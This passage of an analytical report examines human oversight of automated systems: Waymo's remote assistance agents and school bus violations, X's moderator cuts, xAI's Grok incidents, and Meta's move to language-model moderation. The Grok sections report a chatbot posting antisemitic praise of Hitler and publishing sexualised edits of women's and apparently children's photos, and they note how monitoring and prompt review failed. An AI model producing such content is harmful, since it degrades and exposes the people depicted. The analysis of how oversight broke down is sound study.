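Waymo is right that the agent was not driving. The agent could not steer, brake or accelerate, and the car's software carried out the manoeuvre. Under SAE's definitions this was remote assistance. But wrong advice from someone who isn't driving can still lead to a crash, as when a passenger tells a driver that a junction is clear and the driver pulls out in front of a truck.

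Waymo's main safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice. How well this works depends on the kind of advice. Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer with probability *e*, and the car rejects a wrong answer with probability *r*. The chance that a wrong answer gets through is then

*e*(1 − *r*) per question.

If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist, so *r* should be high. If, hypothetically, one answer in 1,000 were wrong and the car rejected 99% of wrong answers, one answer in 100,000 would be wrong and still get through. On East Oltorf Street, the car seems to have asked because its own view of the signals left it uncertain, so it would have had little independent evidence for overruling the answer. In such cases, where the car most needs help, *r* may be close to zero and nearly all wrong answers would get through.

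McNamara's letter is consistent with this. He wrote that Waymo designed the car to refuse unsafe *path suggestions* and, more loosely, that it can reject suggestions if it "deems it appropriate". An answer about a bus's signals is a statement of fact that affects which traffic rule the car applies.

The wrong answer presumably did not switch off the car's other protections. Waymo noted in its recall report that cars passing school buses could still detect and avoid pedestrians, so the car might well have braked in time if a child had stepped out. But drivers have to stay stopped because a child can run out from behind a bus with very little warning, and braking can't fully replace staying stopped.

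A wrong "no" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because the car may drive past children rather than wait for a bus that isn't loading. Waymo could ask another agent to confirm every "no", though two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. It could also keep the car stopped for as long as the car detects what looks like a stop arm. It is not publicly known whether Waymo has done anything like this.

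The agents thus have more authority than the word "advice" suggests, but it is hard to say how much. The cars resolve most requests on their own before an agent replies. If the agent in Novi had not replied, the car might have stayed where it was or gone ahead on its own.

### Waymo's evidence that the system is safe

Waymo relies on an outside audit and its crash record. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, examined the remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its sites. The auditors looked at training, daily operations, and whether the agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them. They confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

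This is good evidence that Waymo trains its agents as it says and that they don't drive the cars, but much weaker evidence about how often they are wrong. The audit took place before the January incident, and Waymo did not give Markey an error rate from it. Self-driving companies also helped write the standard. Interiano told Markey that Aurora, the truck company, "led the charge" in the consortium to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control.

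The crash record is stronger. Waymo wrote that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The IIHS study that Mueller cites also found large reductions. These figures cover the whole system, including the agents, so any mistakes the agents made were not enough to cancel the system's advantage. We can't tell from them whether better remote assistance would have reduced crashes further. They also leave out cases where a car illegally passed a school bus without crashing.

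For the same reason, NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed the answer on East Oltorf Street. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, and Koopman thinks this is the main reason most of the school bus reports come from there. A wrong answer about a road closure would usually leave no public trace unless the car hit something.

Waymo is more open about crashes than Tesla was, since it doesn't ask NHTSA to withhold descriptions of them. But when Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the January incident.

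### Markey's inquiry

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3, 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its agents were in the Philippines. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report that followed in March, has five main findings:

- No company would say how often its remote staff intervene.
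- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
- Only at Waymo does a substantial share of them lack a US driving licence.
- Delays between car and operator vary a lot between companies, and no federal standard limits them.
- Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the January incident casts doubt on this.

Because companies keep the number of requests for remote help secret, nobody outside can turn a count of wrong answers into an error rate. One known mistake could be one in a thousand or one in ten million. Motional came closest to giving useful data, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These figures show that the kind of help has changed, but not how much help the cars need.

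The concerns about licences and delay have less support. Markey's office suggested that the agent in the school bus incident might have lacked a US licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. According to the NTSB report the office cited, the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The agent also didn't need to know American traffic law to answer a question about what the picture showed. The car was standing still, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

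Markey's office also cited research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance. Waymo's agents don't steer, so the extra 100 milliseconds of delay to its overseas centres should matter little.

Markey's first letter warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). At Waymo, such actors could not steer the cars, but they might be able to send false answers to many of them at once. After January 12, that is a more serious worry than Waymo suggests when it describes its agents.

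### Agents, specialists and tacticians

The companies' letters to Markey use different names for much the same job:

| Company | Job title | Where they work | Hours | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Remote assistance agent | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Typically nine-hour shifts | No |
| Zoox | TeleGuidance tactician | United States | Not stated | No |
| Aurora | Remote assistance specialist | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts | No |
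| May Mobility | Remote assistance agent | Michigan | Just under 7 hours of active work | No |
| Motional | Remote vehicle assistance agent | Nevada | Not stated | No |
| Nuro | Remote assistant | United States | Not stated | No |
| Tesla | Remote assistance operator | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work | Up to 10 mph |

Motional told Markey that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators", but it has remote vehicle assistance agents, who approve the car's plan or suggest another one, as remote assistance operators do at other companies. Zoox's "tacticians" give guidance when a car requests it, and the car decides what to do with that guidance, although their title suggests that they direct a fleet.

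None of these titles contains the word "driver". Three of the companies use it for their software: the Waymo Driver, the Aurora Driver and the Nuro Driver. Nuro wrote that its software is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. The names match how the companies divide responsibility, but they don't show how much a particular answer from remote staff influences the car.

Working conditions vary more than duties do, and the job titles don't reflect the differences. May Mobility's agents get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. Uber's mission specialists could spend at most four hours of a shift at the wheel, but they had to watch the road continuously, while Aurora's specialists respond to requests. Even so, people interpret ambiguous images less reliably when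 they are eleven hours into a night shift. Aurora tells its specialists to leave their workstations during breaks and bans retaliation against those who report fatigue, which should help their independence.

Aurora retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as specialists. They know from experience how a truck behaves and what a confusing road looks like, so they bring more skill to the new job than most recruits would. But they no longer have the authority to take the wheel. Aurora says the truck must be safe without them. If nobody replies to a request, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, though this protects less well against a wrong reply than a missing one.

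### What has followed

On March 31, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He conceded that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for operators' location, qualifications and connection delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). As of early December, neither an industry-wide investigation nor the bill appears to have followed.

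Other changes have mostly concerned where remote staff work. A federal transport bill would require them to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), though the provision seems aimed at trucks. The truck company Bot Auto has committed to using only remote staff based in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Such rules may improve security, but they would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because the agent who made it was in Michigan. Requiring companies to report how many requests remote staff receive and how many they answer wrongly would do more to show whether remote assistance works.

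In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the school bus recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

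The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If violations had continued at the same rate for the next four months, until March, about two-thirds of them would have come after the fix. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

The query will also cover the causes of the later incidents and could show how many involved an agent's answer. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

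## X and xAI: moderators, AI tutors and the Grok incidents, 2022 to 2026

Eight days after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed about half of its staff. No incident prompted the cut; Musk said that Twitter, which he later renamed X, was losing more than $4 million a day. The cut can therefore show what happens when a company removes overseers, but not how companies respond to a failure. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and merged with X in 2025, is a better case for studying that response. Its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in July 2025, and about six months later it was editing photographs to undress women at users' request.

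### Which overseers left first

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make X disclose its trust-and-safety staff by job type. The figures run from just before the purchase to the end of May 2023:

| Job type | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
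| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X also cut its public policy staff by almost 80%, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

X kept seven in eight of its contract moderators but only one in five of the engineers who build and repair the tools that find harmful posts. Yoel Roth, then the head of safety, likewise said the day after the mass dismissals that the cuts had affected front-line moderators least. But by losing so many engineers, X also lost much of its systemic oversight.

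After the purchase, X also took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. The total number of moderators had fallen by 13%, so if users sent in as many reports as before, each moderator had about 15% more to do. Waiting times tend to grow faster than workload when moderators are already near capacity, so the loss of moderators could by itself explain an increase of around 20%. The 75% increase is harder to explain that way. X may have given private messages a lower priority, or the engineers who maintained the tools for handling them may have left.

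### Moderator numbers since 2023

X's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act continue the series. Their totals are worldwide because, according to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, its moderators are "not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". The first EU total is also close to the last Australian one, which suggests that both count roughly the same people.

DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) puts that first total at 2,294. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* gives 1,849 for 2024. X's report for April to September, apparently of 2024, lists 1,275, and its report for the second half of 2025 lists 1,059, according to Social Media Today.

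| When | Moderators | Where X reported it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2,720 | To eSafety |
| May 2023 | 2,356 | To eSafety |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,294 | EU report |
| Spring 2024 | 1,849 | EU report |
| Autumn 2024 (probably) | 1,275 | EU report |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | EU report |

X lost about 360 moderators in the seven months after the purchase, when the cuts were in the news, and about 1,300 in the two and a half years after that.

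Whether each moderator now has more work depends on how many people use X. Social Media Today divided 550 million monthly users by 1,849 moderators and got about 297,000 users per moderator. X still claimed 550 million users in May 2026, which would mean about 519,000 for each of its 1,059 moderators. But Social Media Today also reports an estimate by the analytics firm SimilarWeb that only 302 million people used the mobile app that June. That would be about 285,000 per moderator, though it leaves out people who use the website. If X's audience has shrunk that much, the workload may have grown far less than the staff cuts suggest.

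In the report that lists 1,275 moderators, 422 had been in their current role for less than a year. Since the total was falling, experienced moderators must have been leaving faster than the net figures show, unless many of the 422 had moved from other moderation jobs. New moderators can learn the written rules in training, but they have seen fewer borderline cases.

These figures are rough. The experience table in the same report adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated total. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found a similar error in X's figures for the second half of 2025, which list slightly more English-proficient moderators than moderators in total. They advise caution in drawing conclusions from any platform's EU data. Errors of this size can't account for a fall of more than half, but they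 matter a great deal for languages with one or two moderators.

### One moderator for a language

In May 2024 the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* noted that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since the previous report and its coverage of EU languages from eleven to seven. The next table compares X's first report with the one that lists 1,275 moderators. The 2023 figures come from DutchNews.nl and the Daily Dot.

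| Language | Autumn 2023 | Later report, primary language | Later report, secondary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 1,117 | Not listed |
| German | 81 | 69 | 71 |
| French | 52 | 67 | 74 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 5 | 22 |
| Spanish | 20 | 15 | 41 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dutch | 1 | Not listed | Not listed |

X had at least 74 French speakers and 41 Spanish speakers in the later report, even allowing for overlap between the last two columns. Both numbers were higher than in 2023, although the total number of moderators had fallen by 44%. The number of German speakers fell a little, and the number of Portuguese speakers probably fell by a third or more. Most of the moderators X lost seem to have worked only in English.

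The number of languages covered depends partly on whether X counts secondary languages. The later report lists seven primary languages, and its list of secondary languages adds Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian and Polish, with one person each. A company can therefore report wider coverage by asking its existing staff which other languages they speak.

A language's only moderator, working 40 hours a week, is absent for the other 128, when colleagues must use machine translation or wait. According to research reported by The Media Leader, X had one moderator for Bulgarian, which averaged 92,000 posts a day, and roughly the same number for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts. Moderators see only the posts that users or software flag, but an Italian moderator would still have to skip most of them or judge them in seconds. By comparison, TikTok listed 38 moderators for Bulgarian and 29 for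 Croatian, according to INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate.

X's EU policy lead replied at a conference in Brussels that fewer languages did not mean the company was breaking the law, according to *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says* (Kroet, 2024). X also said that automated tools worked better than human reviewers and that it had hired more people to disrupt organised threats. By 2025, its automated moderation included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to X's *TERREG Report 2025*.

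This could be right for spam or for copies of known images, where software compares files faster than any person. X's evidence for it is weak, though. X reports that its automated systems have a recall of 98.65%, meaning they catch that share of rule-breaking posts. To calculate that share, X would need to know about the posts that nobody caught, and a sample of posts already flagged by people would miss many of them. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for its users' content, so the two platforms are not measuring the same thing. X also gave these figures for only seven languages, while the EU asks for all 24 of its official languages.

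Trujillo and colleagues also consider X's entries in the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions implausible. X recorded nearly all of these decisions as made without automation and on the same day that users posted the content. X enters only decisions about illegal content in the database, so the entries don't show how it handles everything else. But outsiders can't use them to check whether software has taken over the work of the moderators who left.

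### Hate speech before and after the purchase

In *X under Musk's leadership*, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues measured hate speech on the platform from the beginning of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all became more common, and likes on hateful posts doubled. Hickey and colleagues had already found a sharp rise immediately after the purchase in a 2023 conference paper, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, and the later study shows that the rise lasted for months.

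Hickey and colleagues do not conclude that the staff cuts caused the rise, and they write that they cannot attribute it to any particular policy at X. The increase began just before Musk took over, when every moderator was still in place. In the first days after the takeover, trolls also ran a campaign to test the new owner, and Roth said that 300 accounts had posted one slur more than 50,000 times. X then let banned users back. It told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and that it gave them no extra scrutiny. It had banned 194 of them for hateful conduct.

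As with crash counts, the number of hateful posts people wrote and the share the platform removed probably both changed at the same time. A comparison with a similar platform that kept its moderators might have helped separate the two changes, but news events and users moving between platforms would have complicated it.

X has responded to findings like these by arguing that the number of hateful posts matters less than the number of people who see them. Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from their level before the spike, and X later adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach" for its practice of hiding posts instead of deleting them. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a slur that nobody reads does little damage, but likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests that people were still seeing them. Only X has the figures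 on views that could settle the matter.

The studies also end too soon to test the effects of the deeper cut in moderators. X had lost only about 13% of its moderators by the end of May 2023. By the time most of the later losses had occurred, it had closed the free data access that researchers relied on.

### The centre of excellence

In January 2024, X announced a "Trust and Safety center of excellence" in Austin, Texas. Bloomberg reported that X planned to hire 100 full-time moderators for it, mainly to work on child sexual exploitation. The announcement came days before Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, was due to answer senators' questions about children's safety online.

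The centre's hundred planned jobs equalled about 8% of the 1,213 trust-and-safety jobs that X had cut by May 2023. But X then employed only 51 moderators directly, so the centre would have almost tripled that group. Moving sensitive work from contractors to employees can help, because an employee is more likely to know which engineer to call when a filter fails, and may find it easier to dispute a rule than someone whose firm needs its contract renewed. Quinn Emanuel gave Cruise similar advice about its crash investigators.

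X does not appear to have published how many of the 100 it hired. According to the EU reports, the number of moderators at X fell by 1,235 between autumn 2023 and the second half of 2025. Even if X hired all 100 during that time, about thirteen others left for each one who joined.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Users on X can bring Grok into any conversation by mentioning its account. Grok's replies appear publicly at once, and no human reads them first. People can therefore oversee Grok only before it replies, when they train and test the model or write its instructions, or afterward, when someone notices a bad post and intervenes.

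In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each question. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed. If carried out, these measures would significantly increase human oversight.

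Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, disabled the account's replies and apologised on July 12. xAI said an update, live for 16 hours, had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it replied to extremists in kind.

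Those 16 hours are hard to reconcile with round-the-clock monitoring. Some of that time passed before anyone provoked the worst replies, so the monitors' actual delay was shorter. But the posts were public and users were sharing screenshots of them, so monitors could soon have found them. xAI's apology does not make clear whether the promised team was not yet working, was slow to notice, or lacked the authority to switch the account off. The review of prompt changes that xAI promised in May should also have caught the old instructions before they went live. That review would have been the more useful safeguard, since one reviewer could have prevented all the posts.

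### From generalist to specialist tutors

On September 12, 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 of its "AI tutors" by email. Business Insider, which obtained the email, reported that tutors were xAI's largest team, with about 1,500 people before the cut. xAI said in the email that it would expand its team of "specialist" tutors and no longer needed most of the "generalists". It wrote on X that it would increase the specialist team tenfold, and advertised for people who knew about science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields.

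The title "tutor" suggests teaching, which is partly accurate. Tutors labelled text, images, audio and video, wrote example answers and rated Grok's answers, and xAI used this material to train the model. Some of this work was systemic oversight, because someone who marks an antisemitic answer as unacceptable helps correct an automated system. Much of it, such as describing what happens in a video, was closer to supplying data.

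Tutors had little authority even when judging Grok's behaviour. A low rating became one of a great many examples, and engineers decided how to use it. Tutors could not stop a release or switch off Grok's account. The dismissals showed that their independence was also limited. In the days before them, xAI had tested tutors on subjects ranging from coding and medicine to Grok's personality to decide who would stay. It cut off the dismissed tutors' access to its systems the same day, although it promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30.

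Neither the email nor xAI's public post linked the change to the July incident. The email attributed it to a review of the company's work with human data. The dismissals came nine weeks after the apology, which may suggest a connection. A more ordinary explanation is that as models improve, they learn less from people who can judge whether an answer is polite and more from people who can tell whether a proof or a diagnosis is right.

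The change would also have been a poor remedy for the July failure. According to xAI, the faulty instructions were separate from the language model that the tutors helped to train, so Grok would have received them however accurately the tutors rated its answers. A chemist or an accountant is no better placed than a generalist to prevent that, and perhaps no better at recognising an antisemitic joke. The "safety" specialists might have been better placed to prevent it if xAI had asked them to test prompt changes before release.

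Uber had also replaced general operators with specialists, but it hired fewer of them and put a second person in each car to keep watch. xAI promised a tenfold increase in specialists, but outsiders can't tell how many that would be because they don't know how many it had in September 2025. xAI does not appear to have reported reaching that target.

The tutors did have information that could have served as a warning. Later that month, Business Insider reported that 12 of the more than 30 current and former xAI workers it had spoken to had come across sexually explicit material in their work, including users' requests for sexual images of children. People inside the company had seen what some users wanted from Grok months before the public scandal. Tutors could flag such material, but their flags did not determine which features xAI released.

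### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any photograph posted on the platform. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok published the results as replies, where the women and everyone else could see them. Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that people used Grok extensively to produce nude images of women and children.

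The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The total would be very large even if the estimate were far off, but the sample can't show how many of the adults had consented.

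Three million images in 11 days is about three per second. If all of X's 1,059 moderators had worked every day and done nothing else, each would have had to check more than 250 images in a shift, or about one every two minutes, and Grok would already have posted them. The people who decide whether a feature is ready and what the model should refuse could have prevented this, but moderators who review posts after publication could not.

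xAI had few of them. CNN reported in January 2026 that its safety team was small compared with those of its rivals and had lost several people in the preceding weeks, including the head of product safety. The Washington Post reported that the team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. CNN also reported that Musk had complained internally about too many restrictions on Grok. If so, authority was lacking as well as staff, since a larger team would have had little effect if the owner overruled it. The departures don't prove that the team would otherwise have stopped the feature, and none of the reporting shows that anyone asked them.

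X's first response was a warning from Musk, who wrote on January 3 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but let people pay to make them. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked everyone from using the account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. These measures changed the software and who could use it, but X did not announce new overseers or new powers for existing ones at the same time.

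That was probably the right place to start for this failure, because a refusal that works prevents the image, while a moderator can only remove it afterwards. But somebody has to check that the refusals work, and Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told the subjects had not consented.

### Regulators and blame

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. The Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It will also examine whether X did so before releasing those functions, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the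 Digital Services Act*. The Commission also widened an investigation of X that it had begun in December 2023.

The timing of the risk assessment matters more for human oversight than the number of moderators. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify serious risks and take reasonable steps against them, but it sets no minimum number of moderators or safety staff. A company with a small team that had the power to delay a feature could therefore comply when one with a large team that nobody consulted did not. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers, rather than for cutting moderators.

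X was still under EU investigation over the images on December 1, 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They also report that X's own 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but discusses it mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to X. That description would have fit X in 2022, but it leaves out the risk the Commission is investigating, which comes from one of X's own features. The EU's database of moderation decisions is little help in tracing the images. X labelled almost all of its entries for the second half of 2025 as synthetic media, including those from months before the editing feature existed, so the label can't show when the problem began.

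Few of the overseers have been publicly blamed for any of this. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a code update, and Musk blamed the illegal images on users. The closest case to Elish's moral crumple zone came earlier, in February 2025, when Grok was under instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. That employee did control the wording, so the blame had some basis. But xAI had let one person change a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval, and it was still promising to fix that three months later.

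## Meta: news curators, moderators and risk reviewers, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has given software much of the work of choosing news topics, reviewing posts, and checking new features for risks before launch. A scandal about its human curators prompted the change in how it chose news topics. Scandals first led the company to add moderators and risk reviewers. It began replacing them with software years later, though no new failure of that kind had forced it to.

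### The Trending curators

In 2014 Facebook added Trending, a list of topics that many users were discussing. Software detected sudden rises in mentions, and contract curators chose which topics to show and wrote a short description of each. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported claims by former contract staff that curators had kept conservative news off the list. Republicans in Congress demanded more transparency (Abutaleb, 2016, *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*).

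On August 26, Facebook announced that people would no longer write the descriptions. Quartz reported that Facebook had dismissed the curators, 15 to 18 people employed by an outside firm. The company wrote in *Search FYI* that it had always hoped to automate the feature but was acting sooner because of the feedback. It said it had found "no evidence of systematic bias", but that the new arrangement would let its team make fewer individual decisions. The people who remained had the narrower job of confirming such things as whether a topic was tied to a current event. They would reject #lunch, for example, because people mention it every day at noon.

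Three days later, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. It stayed up for several hours, although the article misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence, as The Washington Times (2016) noted. Facebook apologised and said its review team had accepted the topic over the weekend because it looked like a real event and enough articles and posts mentioned it.

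So a person had checked the story and let it through. The reviewers could still reject a topic, but they checked whether it was in the news, and a popular hoax can pass that test. A curator who had to summarise the story would have had to read it, and would probably have wondered why no major outlet was carrying it. When Facebook dropped the descriptions, it also lost this fact-check, which nobody had listed among the curators' duties. Of the six conditions of oversight, the reviewers mainly lost information and authority.

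The Washington Post then recorded what was trending every hour and found more fakes, according to Fortune (2016). Nobody had kept a similar record while the curators were there, so the Post's count can't show how many more hoaxes got through without them. No outside body could check everything Facebook was promoting, because each user saw a personalised list. This became easier in January 2017, when Facebook began to show everyone in a region the same topics (*Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, 2017). Facebook closed Trending in June 2018, saying that the feature brought news publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks from Facebook.

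The curators only partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because they chose topics and wrote the text, and so had real control over what they were accused of. But Facebook wrote their guidelines, and they lost their jobs even though its own inquiry had cleared them of systematic bias.

### What "safety and security" counted

In its next reforms, Facebook added people. In May 2017, after users broadcast killings and suicides live, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had. That autumn, after Facebook disclosed that a Russian organisation had bought political advertisements on the site, it told Congress that 10,000 people worked on "safety and security" and that it would double the number by the end of 2018. It later put the total at 30,000 and, in 2021, at 40,000.

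These totals included engineers, investigators, security specialists and policy staff. When the total was 30,000, only about 15,000 were reviewers. Facebook didn't publish how many reviewers were contractors, but Paul Barrett of New York University wrote in a 2020 report on the moderation industry that outside firms employed the overwhelming majority.

Barrett also reported that users and software flagged about three million items a day. If all 15,000 reviewers worked every day, each would have had 200 items to review, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Zuckerberg had acknowledged in November 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. The hiring gave moderators more time per post than they would otherwise have had, but it did little for their independence, since most worked for outside firms that relied on Facebook's contracts.

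Telus International, a Canadian company, cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 because its contract to moderate for Meta had ended. Meta could therefore end the work of about 2,000 overseers without dismissing any of its own employees. More than half of the Telus workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In September 2026 a minority union asked a court to cancel the redundancies, arguing that they were retaliation. The allegation is unproven, and the larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

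### The end of US fact-checking

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after criticism of false stories circulated before that year's US election. It began paying the fact-checkers in 2017. When they rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning and showed the post to fewer people, but the fact-checkers could not delete anything themselves.

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use Community Notes instead. Volunteers write corrections, called notes, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, so the volunteers have less authority than the fact-checkers had. They may have more independence, because Meta doesn't pay them. They have less time in practice, because contributors have to agree on a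 note before it appears, and a false story can spread widely in a few hours.

Zuckerberg also narrowed the automated filters to focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. He was responding to excessive enforcement, and he acknowledged that Meta would now "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

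### From vendors to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would reduce its use of outside vendors and give more enforcement work to advanced AI systems, once these systems consistently outperformed its current methods (Meta, 2026). It said people would still design and evaluate the systems and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

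By June, large language models had taken over more than half of the review requests that used to go to humans, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted to raise this share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same figures, but its headline presents the 90% as a share of staff instead of review requests. If the number of requests stayed the same, raising the AI share from 50% to 90% would cut the human work by four-fifths. The remaining cases would be harder and take longer, so the cut in staff could be smaller.

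Meta has a reasonable case for the change. Its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Human coverage can be thin, as with X's single Dutch moderator. Software can also combine signals that look harmless individually, such as a login from a new place followed by a new password. And it spares people from looking at graphic violence all day, as a commentator quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) points out.

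Meta's average test results are less impressive than the examples it chose for its announcement. In March it reported that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It later reported that, for enforcement in general, AI found 10% more violations than humans and made 13% fewer mistakes. If AI does far better than people on solicitation but only slightly better overall, it may do worse than they do on some other kinds of content, but Meta has not published results for each kind.

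Meta has not published the human catch rate either, so "10% more" could mean a small or a large reduction in missed violations. If reviewers had been finding half of all violations, AI would find 55%, and the share missed would fall from 50% to 45%. If reviewers had been finding 90%, AI would find 99%, and the share missed would fall from 10% to 1%.

Meta employees told the Financial Times that the rollout of AI moderation was too fast, that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected these criticisms. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models had learned from human reviewers' past decisions. They may therefore repeat the reviewers' habitual mistakes, and a smaller human workforce will produce fewer new decisions to learn from. Meta had also told staff to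 switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch called for new tests because results from one model are weak evidence about another.

In November, employees described the result to the Guardian as "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports instead that teams still have half or two-thirds of their staff, but a team that loses two-thirds keeps only one-third. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anybody who could help with a difficult case.

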